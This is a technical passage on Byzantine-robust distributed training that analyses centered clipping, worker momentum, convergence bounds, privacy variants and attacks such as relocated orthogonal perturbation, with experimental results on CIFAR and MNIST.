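In the five-worker example with f = 1 and centre 0, the second-farthest value is 1.2, so the first radius is 1.2. The first step gives (3.9 − 1.2)/4 = 0.675. The radius then falls to 0.525, and the second step gives 0.844. The steps converge to 0.9, with an error of 0.075. This error is smaller than with a fixed radius of 2 or 0.5, and no one has to choose τ.

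For 25 workers of which 5 are Byzantine, the self-tuning rule's coefficient, 2f/(n − 3f), is 1, and no rule can have a coefficient below one third. The formulas Xu and colleagues list give 2.7 for the trimmed mean and 7.1 for the geometric median. These three coefficients are upper bounds on the worst case, so a smaller one may reflect a tighter proof rather than a better rule. The self-tuning rule also loses its advantage as the attackers approach a third of the workers. With 8 attackers among 25 workers, its coefficient is 16 and the geometric median's is 14.3.

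The result largely resolves the objection about the unknown radius, though it requires some repeated clipping steps. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, each step halves the bound on the starting point's influence. One step from a centre with d = e gives a squared error of at most e, so the previous aggregate can again serve as the next centre. The operator still has to supply a sensible f.

### Cost per round and secure aggregation

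Centered clipping needs one distance and one shortened difference per worker, so the server's work grows in proportion to the number of workers, as it does for the coordinate-wise median. With 25 workers, a clipping step needs 25 distances, while Krum needs 300. Clipping with the default settings takes one pass over the vectors, while the geometric median takes several (Karimireddy and colleagues used three in their experiments). Between rounds, the server has to store only the previous aggregate.

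Given v and τ, the server can process each vector without waiting for the others. This saves memory, because the server can add each worker's contribution to a running total as it arrives. Otsuka and colleagues rely on this property in an asynchronous method, where fast workers don't wait for slow ones. The server can't do this with the self-tuning radius, because it has to receive all the vectors before it can sort their distances.

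Karimireddy and colleagues use the same property to claim that clipping is compatible with secure aggregation. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets a server obtain the sum of the workers' vectors without access to any single vector, so the server's operator cannot draw conclusions about an individual's data. A clipping step needs only the sum of the shortened differences.

A standard secure sum is not enough, however, because it relies on the workers to shorten their own differences before encrypting them. A Byzantine worker can skip that step and send a vector of any length, and the server cannot detect this. The protocol itself has to enforce the limit without revealing the vectors. According to *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), computing the lengths of all updates under encryption takes on the order of n·d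 private multiplications, where d is the number of parameters. For 25 workers and a million parameters, that is about 25 million multiplications per round.

The framework reduces this overhead by computing the lengths from low-dimensional versions of the updates. It also derives its clipping bounds from the data and shortens any update longer than the upper bound to the length of the shortest update. Centered clipping could use a similar shortcut for distances from the centre, but the server would enforce the radius only approximately. Each additional clipping step would require another round of private computation, so a good centre matters even more when the server cannot inspect the vectors.

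## What convergence rate the combination guarantees

Worker momentum brings the honest vectors closer together, and a robust rule keeps the server's error in each round proportional to their spread. Theorem VI of the 2021 paper combines these two facts into a convergence guarantee for a whole training run. The guarantee holds for the formal problem described earlier when δ is at most δmax, and it applies to any (δmax, c)-robust aggregator, including centered clipping.

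### The bound

Let F be the gap between the starting loss and the lower bound on the loss, and let T be the number of rounds. With suitable settings for η and α, the squared gradient averaged over the run satisfies

(1/T)·Σ E‖∇f(xₜ₋₁)‖² ≤ 16·√[ σ²(1 + cδn)/(nT) · (10LF + 3cδσ²) ] + 32LF/T + 20σ²(1 + cδn)/(nT)

The printed theorem ends the square root before the bracket that contains LF, but the proof puts the whole product under the root. Only the proof's version gives all the terms the same units.

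The last two terms shrink like 1/T and soon stop mattering. Without the constants, including L, F and c, what remains is

√( (σ²/T)·(1/n + δ) )

The part with 1/n is the ordinary noise of SGD, which the workers average out. The part with δ comes from not knowing which workers are honest. Both parts shrink as the run gets longer, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The bound is on an average over the run, so it holds in expectation for a model picked at random from all T rounds. It does not guarantee anything about the last model, which is the one operators normally keep.

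### How the proof works

The server's aggregate m̂ₜ can differ from the true gradient for two reasons. The average of the honest workers' momentum vectors, m̄ₜ, contains noise and old gradients, so it differs from the true gradient by eₜ = m̄ₜ − ∇f(xₜ₋₁). The attackers also push the aggregate away from that average by aₜ = m̂ₜ − m̄ₜ. The proof bounds both errors and compares them with the progress made in each round.

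1. **Descent.** If η is at most 1/L, smoothness gives f(xₜ) ≤ f(xₜ₋₁) − (η/2)‖∇f(xₜ₋₁)‖² + η‖eₜ‖² + η‖aₜ‖². The loss falls in proportion to the squared gradient unless the errors use up the progress.
2. **Error of the averaged momentum.** If α is at least 8Lη, then E‖eₜ‖² ≤ (1 − 2α/5)·E‖eₜ₋₁‖² + (α/10)·E‖∇f(xₜ₋₂)‖² + (α/10)·E‖aₜ₋₁‖² + 2α²σ²/n. Old errors fade, while fresh noise and the model's own movement add new ones. The condition on α keeps the model from moving too far within the memory of the average.
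3. **Aggregation error.** Lemma 9 bounds the honest spread, and the definition of a robust aggregator turns this into E‖aₜ‖² ≤ 2cδσ²(α + (1 − α)^(t−1)).
4. **Weighted sum.** The proof multiplies the inequality in step 2 by 5η/(2α) and adds it to the one in step 1. With this weight, the fading of old errors exactly offsets the term η‖eₜ‖² in the descent inequality. Summed over all rounds, most terms cancel between neighbouring rounds.

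The result, apart from terms of order σ²/T, is

average squared gradient ≤ 4F/(ηT) + 10ασ²(2/n + cδ) + 10cδσ²/(αT)

The last term comes from the noise in each worker's first gradient, which fades slowly. It is the source of the 3cδσ² in the theorem.

A smaller α reduces the middle term, but step 2 requires α ≥ 8Lη, so the proof sets α = 8Lη. The middle term then grows with η while the other two shrink. The terms balance when η and α are both proportional to 1/√T, so a longer run uses more momentum. Karimireddy and colleagues note that many earlier analyses treated momentum as a perturbed version of plain SGD, an approach that works only when α stays constant. Their proof treats momentum as a way to reduce noise in the gradient estimate, so α can approach zero.

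For 25 workers of which 5 are Byzantine, with c = 2.5 and LF = σ², the theorem's α is about 2.5/√T. This gives β ≈ 0.975 for a run of 10,000 rounds and β ≈ 0.9975 for a million. The memory of the average, 1/α, grows from about 40 rounds to 400 but shrinks as a share of the run. Without attackers, α would be about 6.3/√T, so the theorem uses more momentum and a learning rate about 2.5 times smaller when attackers are present.

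The remark after the theorem gives the same advice in words, but its formula contradicts that advice. The formula makes η and α proportional to √(1/n + δ), so both would increase with the number of attackers. In the theorem, this factor is in the denominator.

### From a permanent error to a vanishing one

Setting α = 1 in the proof removes the momentum. The attackers' part of the middle term, 10cδασ², then equals 10cδσ² however long training lasts, which is 5σ² when cδ = 0.5. Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces this to 0.5σ², and β = 0.99 reduces it to 0.05σ², but it goes to zero only if α shrinks as the planned run gets longer.

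These values are upper bounds from one proof, and a better analysis might lower them. For memoryless rules, though, Theorem II gives a lower bound of order δσ² on the squared gradient, even with the best learning rate. Worker momentum with a suitable rule eventually brings the squared gradient below that bound.

### What the attackers cost in rounds

By the short form, reaching an average squared gradient of ε takes about σ²(1/n + δ)/ε² rounds. With 25 workers, 1/n is 0.04. If 5 of them are Byzantine, the sum 1/n + δ is 0.24, so the same accuracy takes six times as many rounds. Adding workers in the same proportions helps very little:

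| Workers | 1/n (no attackers) | 1/n + δ (20% Byzantine) | Rounds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.201 | 201 |

Going from 25 workers to 1,000 cuts the number of rounds by only 16% under attack, compared with 97.5% without attackers. By this formula, a run with a fraction δ of attackers always needs at least as many rounds as an attack-free run with 1/δ workers, which is 5 workers here. The multiplier in the last column equals one plus the number of attackers, so 5 attackers among 1,000 workers would again multiply the number of rounds by 6.

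Operators often raise the learning rate in proportion to n when they add workers. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore recommend scaling it with 1/(1/n + δ) instead when training is under attack. In the first row of the table, this makes the factor 4.2 instead of 25.

### What the constant c does to the bound

The full bound has cδ wherever the short form has δ. For centered clipping, Theorem IV gives c = 4000 and δmax = 0.1, so the guarantee does not cover 5 attackers among 25 workers. It covers two attackers, but 1 + cδn is then 8,001, and the other bracket grows from 10LF to 10LF + 960σ².

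If LF = σ² and the target for the average squared gradient is 0.1σ², the theorem requires about 10,000 rounds without attackers and about 8 billion with two attackers and c = 4000. The bound shows that centered clipping converges and how the error depends on T, but the round counts it gives are too large to use for planning a run.

Theorem VI assumes only that a rule meets the definition of robustness, so it also applies to other rules, which have much smaller constants. The next table converts the robustness coefficients κ quoted earlier into c and applies the theorem to 5 attackers among 25 workers, again with LF = σ².

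| Rule | κ | c | Rounds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value any rule could have | 0.33 | 0.83 | 5.4 |
| Clipping with the self-tuning radius, repeated | 1 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 6.7 | 48 |
| Geometric median | 7.1 | 17.8 | 186 |

With the self-tuning radius, reaching the target of 0.1σ² takes about 160,000 rounds, which is long but conceivable. The κ values below the first row are upper bounds on each rule's worst case, so the table compares proven guarantees and does not predict which rule trains best. These guarantees also hold for every set of vectors, so the proof's gap about independence does not affect them.

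### A faster variant with corrected momentum

Ordinary momentum mixes in gradients from earlier parameter values. Momentum-based variance reduction (MVR) corrects for this. In each round, a worker computes two gradients on the same mini-batch, one at the current parameters and one at the previous ones, and sends

dₜ = α·gₜ(xₜ₋₁) + (1 − α)·[ dₜ₋₁ + gₜ(xₜ₋₁) − gₜ(xₜ₋₂) ]

The difference of the two gradients estimates how much the true gradient has changed since the last round, and adding it brings the old average up to date. The honest average then has no systematic error from old gradients, only noise. With any robust aggregator, Theorem VII of the 2021 paper gives a bound of order

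( Lσ·√(cδ + 1/n) / T )^(2/3)

with F again treated as a constant. Reducing this bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for ordinary momentum. Attackers also cost less. With c = 1, the full version of the theorem multiplies the rounds by about 2.7 for 5 attackers among 25 workers, where Theorem VI gave 6.

The faster rate requires a stronger assumption. Theorem VI assumes only that the true gradient changes smoothly. MVR also requires the mini-batch gradients to do so, in the sense that E‖gₜ(x) − gₜ(y)‖² ≤ L²‖x − y‖² for the parameter values x and y of successive rounds. The loss |x − ξ|, with the data point ξ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, violates this assumption. Averaged over ξ, its gradient is x for parameters in that range, which is smooth. But each single gradient jumps from −1 to +1 as x passes ξ, so the expected squared difference between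 the gradients at x and y is 2|x − y|. When x and y are close enough, this exceeds any fixed multiple of |x − y|².

The proof also assumes that every worker's first batch is T times the usual size. Otherwise the noise in the first gradient would fade too slowly, because α now shrinks like T^(−2/3). For 10,000 rounds with 32 images per batch, each worker would need 320,000 images in the first round, more than six times the CIFAR-10 training set. Karimireddy and colleagues use the large first batch to simplify the calculation and say that varying the step size and momentum weight during the run would make it unnecessary.

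The experiments in the 2021 paper use ordinary momentum, so its evidence for robust MVR is theoretical. Other fast methods also need extra computation. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* describes the full gradients that one variance-reduced method occasionally computes as a significant computational burden on large datasets. The paper's own method, Byz-DM21, never computes a full gradient, but it converges at the slower rate of ordinary momentum. Its theorem allows any Byzantine share below one half.

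### What "optimal" means here

Karimireddy and colleagues state in the introduction to the 2021 paper that their methods obtain "optimal rates". This has been proven for δ = 0. Arjevani and colleagues proved in 2019 that, on smooth non-convex problems with noise of bounded variance, no algorithm that uses noisy gradients can improve on the order σ/√N after N gradients. Theorem VI reaches σ/√(nT) with nT gradients, so it matches this lower bound in both the number of rounds and the number of workers.

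Under the stronger smoothness assumption, the corresponding lower bound falls like N^(−2/3). Theorem VII matches it in the number of rounds but not in the number of workers. The theorem's bound falls like n^(−1/3) as workers are added, whereas one machine computing all nT gradients in sequence would give n^(−2/3). With 25 workers, the bound shrinks by a factor of 2.9 instead of 8.5. This gap may be unavoidable because parallel workers can't compute in sequence, but the cited lower bound does not establish that.

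Karimireddy and colleagues note that when a mean is estimated from partly corrupted data, part of the error remains no matter how many samples are used. They conclude by analogy that the δ term cannot be improved when there are attackers. Their Theorem III proves this for one round, but it does not cover an algorithm that tracks workers over T rounds.

The same kind of argument extends to whole histories. Suppose an honest worker draws a rare large gradient with probability δ/(2T) in each round. Over the run, δn/2 workers draw one on average, so by Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1/2, at most δn workers do. In a second problem without rare gradients, the attackers can copy the complete histories of those workers. No server can then tell the two problems apart, even if it keeps records of every round. The true gradients differ by σ√(δ/(2T)), so no algorithm can avoid a squared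 error of order δσ²/T.

That is far below the √(δσ²/T) in Theorem VI. With σ = 1, δ = 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, the two values are 0.00002 and 0.0045. The same gap exists without attackers, where estimating one fixed gradient leaves an error of σ²/(nT) but the lower bound for non-convex problems is σ/√(nT). So it is plausible that the δ term is also the best possible on non-convex problems, but the 2021 paper does not prove it.

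*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* had already proved a lower bound for convex problems. It considers a linear loss on the interval from −D to D, with δ below 0.1. Any algorithm that comes within ε of the minimum with probability at least two thirds needs on the order of δ²σ²D²/ε² rounds. The factor is δ² rather than δ because the proof uses Gaussian noise, which has few large values for attackers to copy. With the rare gradients of the previous argument, the same linear problem requires a number of rounds proportional to δ. At δ = 0.1, these factors differ by a factor of ten, so an operator whose noise is nearly Gaussian may lose much less to attackers than Theorem VI suggests.

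Shi and colleagues have since set lower bounds beside upper bounds for non-convex problems too, counting only the error that more gradients can remove.

### Losses without a fixed smoothness limit

Several papers from 2026 prove similar guarantees under other assumptions. Theorem VI assumes that a single constant L bounds how fast the gradient changes everywhere. Even f(x) = x⁴ has no such constant, because its curvature, 12x², grows indefinitely. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the bound L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖, which grows with the size of the gradient. The function x⁴ satisfies this bound with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1.

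The Byz-NSGDM method aggregates worker momentum with a robust rule and rescales the aggregate to length one before each step. Attackers can still turn a step in the wrong direction, but they cannot make it longer. Like the proof of Theorem VI, the proof uses a descent inequality, a bound on the two errors and a weighted sum. With a momentum weight α of about 1/√T and a step length proportional to T^(−3/4), the smallest expected gradient length over the run is at most of order T^(−1/4) plus 4κζ. The floor 4κζ disappears when all workers have the same data. The rate is the same as in Theorem VI because this bound is on the gradient's length, not its square.

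The condition on the step length helps operators because it involves only L₁, κ and T, whereas the learning rate in Theorem VI also depends on σ², L, F and δ, which nobody knows exactly beforehand. Bolatov and colleagues ran their MNIST experiments for 1,500 iterations with β = 0.9. The theorem requires a β of about 0.974 for that many iterations, so the experiments test the method but not with the settings the guarantee requires.

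The guarantee also measures robustness by average distance instead of average squared distance, which weakens the bound when there are few attackers. Suppose 24 of 25 workers send 0 and one sends 1. The server has to return 0, because the 1 may be forged, in which case the honest vectors are all 0. But if the 1 is honest and one of the zeros is forged, the true average is 1/24, and the definition holds only if κ is at least 0.52. A single attacker therefore raises the noise part of the bound from about 0.4σ/T^(1/4) to at least 2.5σ/T^(1/4). Where noise dominates, offsetting this increase takes more than 1,000 times as many rounds, whereas by the short form of Theorem VI, one attacker among 25 workers only doubles the number of rounds.

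### Adding differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single data record from the messages a worker sends. Changing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small chance of failure, where ε is the privacy budget. Workers achieve this by limiting the norm of each message and adding random noise to it. This noise makes malicious messages harder to distinguish from honest ones, so privacy conflicts with robustness to attacks.

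*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) combines clipping and worker momentum in a method called Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. Each worker keeps a running average of its gradients and a record of what it has sent so far. It clips the difference between the two, adds noise and sends the result. The server keeps a separate running total for every worker, which smooths out the privacy noise, and applies a robust rule to these totals. Clipping here limits what a message reveals, and the robust rule defends against the attackers.

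For d parameters and h honest workers, the average squared gradient is, with high probability, at most of order R + R^(2/3) times a constant that depends on the problem, where

R = √d/(√h·ε) + √κ·√d/ε + √κ

This bound does not shrink with T, because workers send more messages over more rounds and must add more noise to each one to stay within the privacy budget. The middle term is the extra error from requiring both privacy and robustness. With 20 honest workers, a million parameters, κ = 1 and ε = 8, the three terms are about 28, 125 and 1. The squared gradient at the start of training is at most 2LF, so a bound this large guarantees nothing for such a model. A budget of ε = 8 is also loose, since e^8 is about 3,000.

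Islamov and colleagues make milder assumptions than much earlier work on this combination, which often required a hard limit on the length of all gradients. They assume smooth losses and sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. This noise assumption is stronger than the bounded variance in Theorem VI. They criticise DP-BREM, a private method from 2025, for assuming that the workers' momentum vectors are independent and identically distributed, and point out that its claimed rate contradicts a known lower bound. Their own analysis does not need that independence because it requires a rule whose guarantee holds for every set of vectors.

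Without privacy noise, their method reduces to ordinary worker momentum, for which they prove a separate bound that holds with high probability as well as on average. The error falls like 1/√(hT) to a floor that vanishes when all workers have the same data. The simplified theorem divides all the noise terms by √h, including the one caused by attackers, so the attackers' effect would disappear as workers are added. This is hard to reconcile with the aggregation error, which does not depend on the number of workers. The printed formula also lacks a closing bracket, so anyone using this improvement should check it against the full theorem.

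In one set of MNIST experiments, the attackers sent −10 times the honest workers' mean, and Byz-Clip21-SGD2M matched or beat the other private methods. That attack uses a large vector, though, while worker momentum is meant to counter a small, steady bias.

### Replacing the SGD step with Muon

The robust version of Muon by Malinovsky and colleagues changes the step that follows aggregation. Its convergence bound applies to the gradient's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is never smaller than its Frobenius norm. Without attackers, a momentum weight of order T^(−1/2) and a step size of order T^(−3/4) give a rate of T^(−1/4), the same as for Byz-NSGDM. With attackers and identical data, every remaining term in the bound also goes to zero as T grows under these settings.

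If the loss also has a smoothly changing second derivative, workers can evaluate their gradients at points slightly ahead of the current parameters. Without attackers, this reduces the number of rounds needed to reach a gradient of length ε from order ε⁻⁴ with ordinary momentum to order ε^(−3.5). MVR needs fewer still, of order ε⁻³.

A further theorem accounts for the fact that Muon computes its step only approximately. If the error is at most a fraction q, the progress per round shrinks by the same fraction. In practice, Muon repeats a fast matrix procedure five times, and Malinovsky and colleagues state that this does not by itself guarantee a small q.

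Not all of these newer proofs cover centered clipping as the server's rule. The main Muon theorem requires a rule that does not need the honest spread as an input, which excludes clipping with a radius based on that spread. The definitions used for Byz-NSGDM and the private method also exclude clipping with a fixed radius, but clipping with the self-tuning radius meets the private method's definition when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

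The experiments don't establish how much the optimiser contributes to robustness. In one set of runs, 5 of 25 workers were Byzantine, and training used the geometric median of small-group averages. Under one attack, a ResNet-18 reached 84.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Muon and 29.7% with ordinary SGD. But these runs lasted only 500 rounds, and Muon learns much faster even without attackers. In a fairer test, Malinovsky and colleagues started Muon and a method that only rescales each layer's update from the same trained model, and ran both for 200 more rounds. Without an attack, Muon reached 91.4% and the rescaling method 90.8%. Muon lost 1.9 percentage points less when attackers reversed the honest direction and 0.8 points less under another attack, though the 95% interval for the second difference, −0.4 to 1.9, includes zero.

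## Choosing the settings and testing them under attack

The settings in Theorem VI depend on quantities that nobody knows exactly, so operators take their settings from published experiments and adjust them in trial runs. The defence has four settings: the momentum weight β, the clipping radius τ, the number of clipping steps per round, and the centre.

### Momentum, radius, steps and centre

The momentum weight, β, is the first setting to choose because the radius depends on it. The main published experiments use 0.9 or 0.99, and the theorem's value for a run of 10,000 rounds lies in between. When Özfatura and colleagues tested centered clipping, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 increased accuracy under ALIE from 80.1% to 84.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.9% to 59.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

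When the attackers only trained on wrong labels, which did little damage, CIFAR-10 accuracy was slightly lower with the higher momentum weight, at 85.5% for β = 0.99 compared with 86.8% for β = 0.9. Because β = 0.99 also needs a longer settling period, 0.9 is the safer starting value. The higher value is worth trying where the same workers take part in every round.

The clipping radius τ depends on how the workers compute their momentum. Karimireddy and colleagues use τ = 100 by default, but this value is for the library form of momentum. An operator who uses the averaged form has to multiply τ by 1 − β.

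| β | Default τ, library form | Same radius, averaged form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 |

If an operator copies τ = 100 into code that uses the averaged form of momentum at β = 0.99, the clipping radius will be 100 times too large. Five attackers among 25 workers could then move the aggregate by up to 20 in one round instead of 0.2.

This conversion makes the two forms equivalent, but it does not fit the radius to the noise. Karimireddy and colleagues say that τ should be proportional to the variance of the updates, but in their theorem it is proportional to the square root of the spread ρ², so it should follow the standard deviation. Raising β from 0 to 0.99 divides the standard deviation of honest workers' updates by 14 and the default radius by 100. Relative to the noise, the default is seven times tighter at β = 0.99 than without momentum.

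A radius from another project is also of limited use, because gradient length depends on the model, the loss and the batch size. An operator can first train on trusted machines and record D, the root-mean-square distance of the workers' vectors from the previous aggregate. The best radius under the simple bound derived earlier is about D if a fifth of the workers may be Byzantine, and about 1.5D if a tenth may be. D changes during training, so the trial should cover a full run, including any cuts in the learning rate. The self-tuning radius of Gaucher and colleagues requires no trial, but it requires several clipping steps.

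Another option is to make the radius a multiple of the length of the last model step. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) studies a related method that does this. The operator then has to choose the multiplier, and the paper's experiments test how sensitive the method is to that choice.

One clipping step per round, the default, can be too few when the centre is poor or the radius τ is small. With l steps, the aggregate can move up to lτ in a round.

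A server that restarts from a saved model should also restore the last aggregate, which is the default centre. If the centre resets to zero while the workers keep their full momentum, and the radius is small, the aggregate needs many rounds to catch up.

### The 2021 experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues tested these defaults by training ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes over the training data). They used 25 workers with 32 images per batch and a learning rate of 0.1, which they cut to 0.01 at epoch 75. They compared centered clipping with Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean, each at β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99.

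The Byzantine workers ran one of four attacks: ALIE, IPM with ε = 0.1, bit flipping (reversing the sign of their gradients), or label flipping (training on wrong labels). Momentum generally helped every rule, and centered clipping did best in almost all combinations. Under ALIE and IPM, its accuracy came very close to that of plain averaging without attackers.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of attackers. According to the main text and the figure caption, 11 of the 25 workers were Byzantine under IPM and 5 under the other attacks, but the appendix gives 11 for all attacks. The appendix is more likely to be right, because the comparison run without attackers used 14 workers, which is 25 minus 11, and the ALIE multiplier fits only 11 attackers. The number of attackers affects the length of the runs, because the training set was divided among the honest workers. A run of 100 epochs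 takes about 7,800 rounds with 20 honest workers and about 11,200 with 14.

Both numbers exceed the limit of one tenth of workers in the proof for centered clipping, so the evidence that the method works here is experimental. Each setting was run with only two random seeds, which is too few to show how much the results vary by chance.

A more serious limitation is that the attackers don't send unusually long vectors in any of the four attacks. Plain averaging withstands IPM at this strength and dilutes ALIE's shift. When 5 attackers use bit flipping, the plain average shrinks to roughly 60% of the honest mean but doesn't reverse direction. Centered clipping with a wide enough radius is the same as plain averaging. The paper reports plain averaging only without attackers, so the main experiments can't separate the effect of clipping from that of momentum. In a separate comparison with another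 defence, attackers did send huge random vectors, and clipping withstood them even without momentum.

The appendix also reports a test on MNIST in which workers took 1, 2, 8 or 32 local training steps between aggregations. With centered clipping, more local steps gave faster convergence and higher accuracy. The test had no attackers, so it shows only that the rule does not interfere with local training.

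### How much the radius matters

Karimireddy and colleagues call centered clipping "very stable" to the choice of its settings, based on tests of every combination of three radii (0.1, 10 and 1,000) and three numbers of steps (1, 3 and 5). They ran these tests without momentum to isolate the effect of the two settings, although they recommend using the method with momentum.

The widest radius, 1,000, also makes the test hard to interpret. Gradients of a network like this are normally far shorter than that, so the server would have clipped almost nothing. If accuracy is as good at that radius as at the others, plain averaging could have handled the attacks in the test.

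Özfatura and colleagues found that the radius matters a lot when workers use momentum and have different data. They tested the averaged form with τ = 0.1 and τ = 1. The next table shows the accuracy of centered clipping under IPM when 5 of 25 workers were Byzantine and each worker had its own mix of CIFAR-10 classes.

| β | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.1% | 65.7% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 84.5% |
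| 0.99 | 48.6% | 83.8% |

A tenfold change in the radius makes a difference of less than three percentage points without momentum, which agrees with the 2021 finding, but 35 points at β = 0.99. IPM does not cause the 35-point difference, because training on these data with τ = 0.1 and momentum failed to converge even without attackers. In another test without attackers, again with different data on each worker, the same radius at β = 0.99 kept MNIST accuracy below that of other rules. At β = 0.99, a radius of 0.1 in the averaged form equals 10 in the library form, so it is not extreme by the standards of the 2021 grid.

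Özfatura and colleagues suspect that the small factor 1 − β and the small radius together make the server learn too slowly. A short calculation supports this. Suppose that every received vector lies at the same distance H from the centre, and that H is larger than τ. Clipping then multiplies every difference by τ/H, so one step gives

v_new = v + (τ/H)·(m̄ − v)

where m̄ is here the mean of all received vectors. The server's aggregate has become a running average with weight τ/H, on top of the workers' own running averages. With H = 2 and τ = 0.1, it adds about 19 rounds of delay to the 99 that β = 0.99 already causes.

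Momentum reduces H, and with it the additional delay, when all workers have the same data, but both stay large when the workers' data differ. This fits the milder effect on identical data, where accuracy under IPM at β = 0.99 was 74.6% with τ = 0.1 and 85.8% with τ = 1.

Delay may not be the whole explanation, because some runs collapsed. Under label flipping on MNIST, with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.99, Özfatura and colleagues report an average accuracy of 52.7% with a standard deviation of 43 points. This spread means that some runs learned the task while others ended near 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. Özfatura and colleagues say every result averages five runs, but these figures exactly match two runs, at 9.74% and 95.74%, so some results may average fewer than five.

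The radius can also be too large. Özfatura and colleagues observed that centered clipping was more prone to diverge at τ = 10 and above, so they left those values out. Their tests therefore match the 2021 default only at β = 0.99, where it is τ = 1. The default is τ = 10 at β = 0.9 and τ = 100 without momentum.

The learning rates may not match either. Both papers give 0.1, but Özfatura and colleagues write their algorithm in the averaged form, while the 2021 paper gives its rate alongside a radius that belongs to the library form. If each paper's code uses the form indicated, the 2021 runs at β = 0.99 took steps about 100 times as large for the same gradients.

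### An attack built around the centre

Özfatura and colleagues chose these settings to test their own attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP). It exploits the fact that an attacker can work out the centre in advance and that centered clipping limits how far a vector lies from the centre but not in which direction.

The server will use the aggregate m̂ as its next centre. A worker that keeps the last two models can calculate m̂ by subtracting the newer from the older and dividing by the learning rate η.

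The standard attacks do not use this knowledge. ALIE and IPM start from the current honest mean, which lies some distance from the centre. If the server clips such a vector, it shortens the whole difference from the centre, including the part that points towards the honest mean. Some of the attacker's limited distance therefore moves the aggregate in the right direction. ROP starts from the centre and uses all of the distance for the perturbation.

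In each round, the attacker takes four steps:

1. It recovers the centre v from the last two models.
2. It computes a target, λv + (1 − λ)m̄, where m̄ is the honest workers' mean momentum. The default is λ = 0.9.
3. It takes a vector whose entries are all 1, removes the component that points along the target, and scales the remainder to length 1. Call the result u.
4. Every Byzantine worker sends v + z·u, with z = 1 by default.

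In a model with two parameters, suppose the last aggregate was (2, 0) and the attackers use it alone as the target. The component of (1, 1) along (2, 0) is (1, 0), which leaves u = (0, 1), and the attackers send (2, 1). This vector is at distance 1 from the centre, so a server with τ = 1 leaves it unchanged. A larger z would not help the attackers, because the server would shorten the difference to 1. Özfatura and colleagues tried z = 1, 10 and 100 and found all three equally effective against centered clipping.

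The perturbation has to point the same way from round to round to accumulate. It does because the attacker always starts from the same vector of ones and momentum keeps the target from changing quickly. In a model with a million parameters, a typical target has only a small component along the vector of ones, so the attack shifts every parameter by nearly the same amount, about 0.001, in every round. A server could look for that pattern, but the attacker could start from any other fixed vector instead.

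Worker momentum brings the honest vectors closer together, which weakens ALIE but gives little protection against ROP, because ROP is limited by the server's clipping radius τ and not by the spread of the honest vectors. If the server clips none of the honest vectors and their mean stays steady, the aggregate settles at a distance of δτ/(1 − δ) from that mean. With τ = 1 and a fifth of the workers Byzantine (δ = 0.2), this distance is 0.25.

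In the earlier one-parameter example, attackers who always send the centre plus 1, the edge of the clipping radius, cause an excess loss of about 0.31, compared with 0.00006 for ALIE against clipping at β = 0.99. A radius of 1 is far too wide for this example, since honest vectors have a standard deviation of 0.07. With a radius of about 0.07, attackers at the edge cause an excess loss of about 0.004.

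In this simple model, shrinking the radius τ below the honest vectors' typical distance H brings no further benefit. Clipping then weakens the honest vectors' pull as much as the attackers', and the aggregate settles about δH/(1 − δ) from the honest mean, whatever τ is. The wide radius has another disadvantage, because the displaced aggregate becomes the next centre. In the example with τ = 1, this centre is more than three times as far from the honest average as the condition of Shi and colleagues allows.

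Özfatura and colleagues also argue that ROP is hard to detect by angle. Under attack, with τ = 1 and β = 0.99, the Byzantine vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.27 to the previous aggregate, compared with 0.04 for the honest mean. A server that looked for vectors pointing away from its last aggregate would flag the honest workers first. Part of the Byzantine vectors' similarity arises because the previous aggregate already contains the attack's earlier perturbations.

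### What the attack cost

Özfatura and colleagues trained with 25 clients (workers), 5 of them Byzantine. They kept the number of epochs, the batch size and the nominal learning rates of the 2021 runs. In the runs where data differed between clients, each client got a random mix of classes and a different number of images. FMNIST, one of the datasets, consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives average accuracy at β = 0.99, with τ = 1 for clipping.

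| Dataset | Clipping, IPM | Clipping, ALIE | Clipping, ROP | Trimmed mean, ROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, same data | 90.7% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, same data | 85.8% | 84.6% | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100, same data | 61.0% | 59.0% | 19.2% | 35.2% |
| MNIST, different data | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| FMNIST, different data | 90.0% | 87.3% | 75.2% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, different data | 83.8% | 60.8% | 26.4% | 49.3% |

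Özfatura and colleagues report that clipping on identical data lost 7 percentage points of accuracy on FMNIST, nearly 35 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on CIFAR-100, compared with training without attackers. With different data, they report a loss of almost 20% on FMNIST, but their table suggests about 15 points, since clipping reached 90% there under the mildest attacks. On MNIST, ROP lowered accuracy by 20 to 25 points without momentum but hardly at all with it. On CIFAR-10 with different data, ROP prevented convergence from the start of training.

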